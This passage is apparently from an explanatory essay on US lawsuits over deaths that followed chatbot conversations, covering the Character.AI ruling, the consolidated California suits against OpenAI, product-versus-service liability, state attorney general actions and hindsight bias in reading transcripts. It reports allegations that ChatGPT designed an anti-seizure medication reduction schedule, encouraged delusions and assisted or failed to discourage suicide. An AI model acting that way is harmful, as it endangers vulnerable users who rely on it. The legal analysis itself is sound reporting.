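The knowledge condition doesn't arise in every death that follows a chatbot's advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They allege that ChatGPT itself gave bad medical advice, not that it should have detected a hidden purpose.

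### What courts have decided

The leading ruling on foreseeability predates these suits. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*). Under Florida law, a business owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and Conway accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged one. She also left open whether Google, which had close ties to the company, could be liable for aiding its alleged misconduct.

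*Garcia* decided less than headlines suggested, because a judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The alleged risk was also general, that a product designed this way would harm some of its young users, so nobody had to show that Character.AI knew about Sewell. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design and not the ideas expressed in it, which shifts the focus further from what any particular reply revealed.

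The same issue now dominates the Californian cases. A court order early in 2026 brought the state suits together, including Raine, Shamblin and Adams. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more and said the litigation could take years (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 suits before him, including Habib. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families call it a defective product. The Soelberg estate's federal suit is proceeding separately.

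That classification matters because most American states hold the seller of a defective product strictly liable, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains. A family that proves a design defect and a resulting death doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or that it knew about their child. If ChatGPT is a service, the families must rely mainly on negligence, which makes what OpenAI should have foreseen central to their case. The Minnesota article notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. If the families won because ChatGPT was classified as a product, they would be compensated, but the question of culpable knowledge would remain largely unanswered.

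State governments have taken a third route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages, so their suits are better read as one argument than as eight independent ones. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policy. To prove that a company misled the public, a state can compare the company's advertising with what the company knew about its users as a whole. Such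 general knowledge may be enough for that claim, though it seldom makes a single reply culpable.

### Reading a conversation after a death

Everyone who reads these transcripts knows how they ended, which can make them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. This bias affects judgments of negligence in particular. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision not to pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but a majority of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city negligent.

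Selection makes the problem worse, because a reader of the complaint sees the alarming messages one after another, without the homework and small talk between them. OpenAI makes this point when it asks for a "full reading" of the history. By the Raines' figures, Adam was exchanging more than 300 chats a day with ChatGPT by April 2025, while the software flagged a little over 20 messages a week, or roughly one in a hundred.

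The families can rightly reply that the moderation scores and ChatGPT's own description of Adam's suicidal thoughts as active both date from before his death, when nobody knew the outcome. Twenty flags a week is also a lot for one teenager, however much else he wrote. A doctor would not take a patient's report of a suicide attempt less seriously because they had spent most of the appointment discussing football. Hindsight bias is a strong reason for caution about Mathias's interest in the Stoics and about whether anyone could have predicted that Soelberg would kill his mother, but a weak one where the user said outright what he was going to do.

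A court could reduce hindsight bias by having clinicians read the full conversations one message at a time and mark where they would have stepped in. The court would mix in conversations from distressed users who came to no harm, and would not tell the clinicians which users had died. The clinicians would probably agree on a point weeks before Adam's death. For Mathias, some might step in at the first dark remark about philosophy and others not until late March, and that disagreement would be evidence of how much a reasonable assistant should have noticed.
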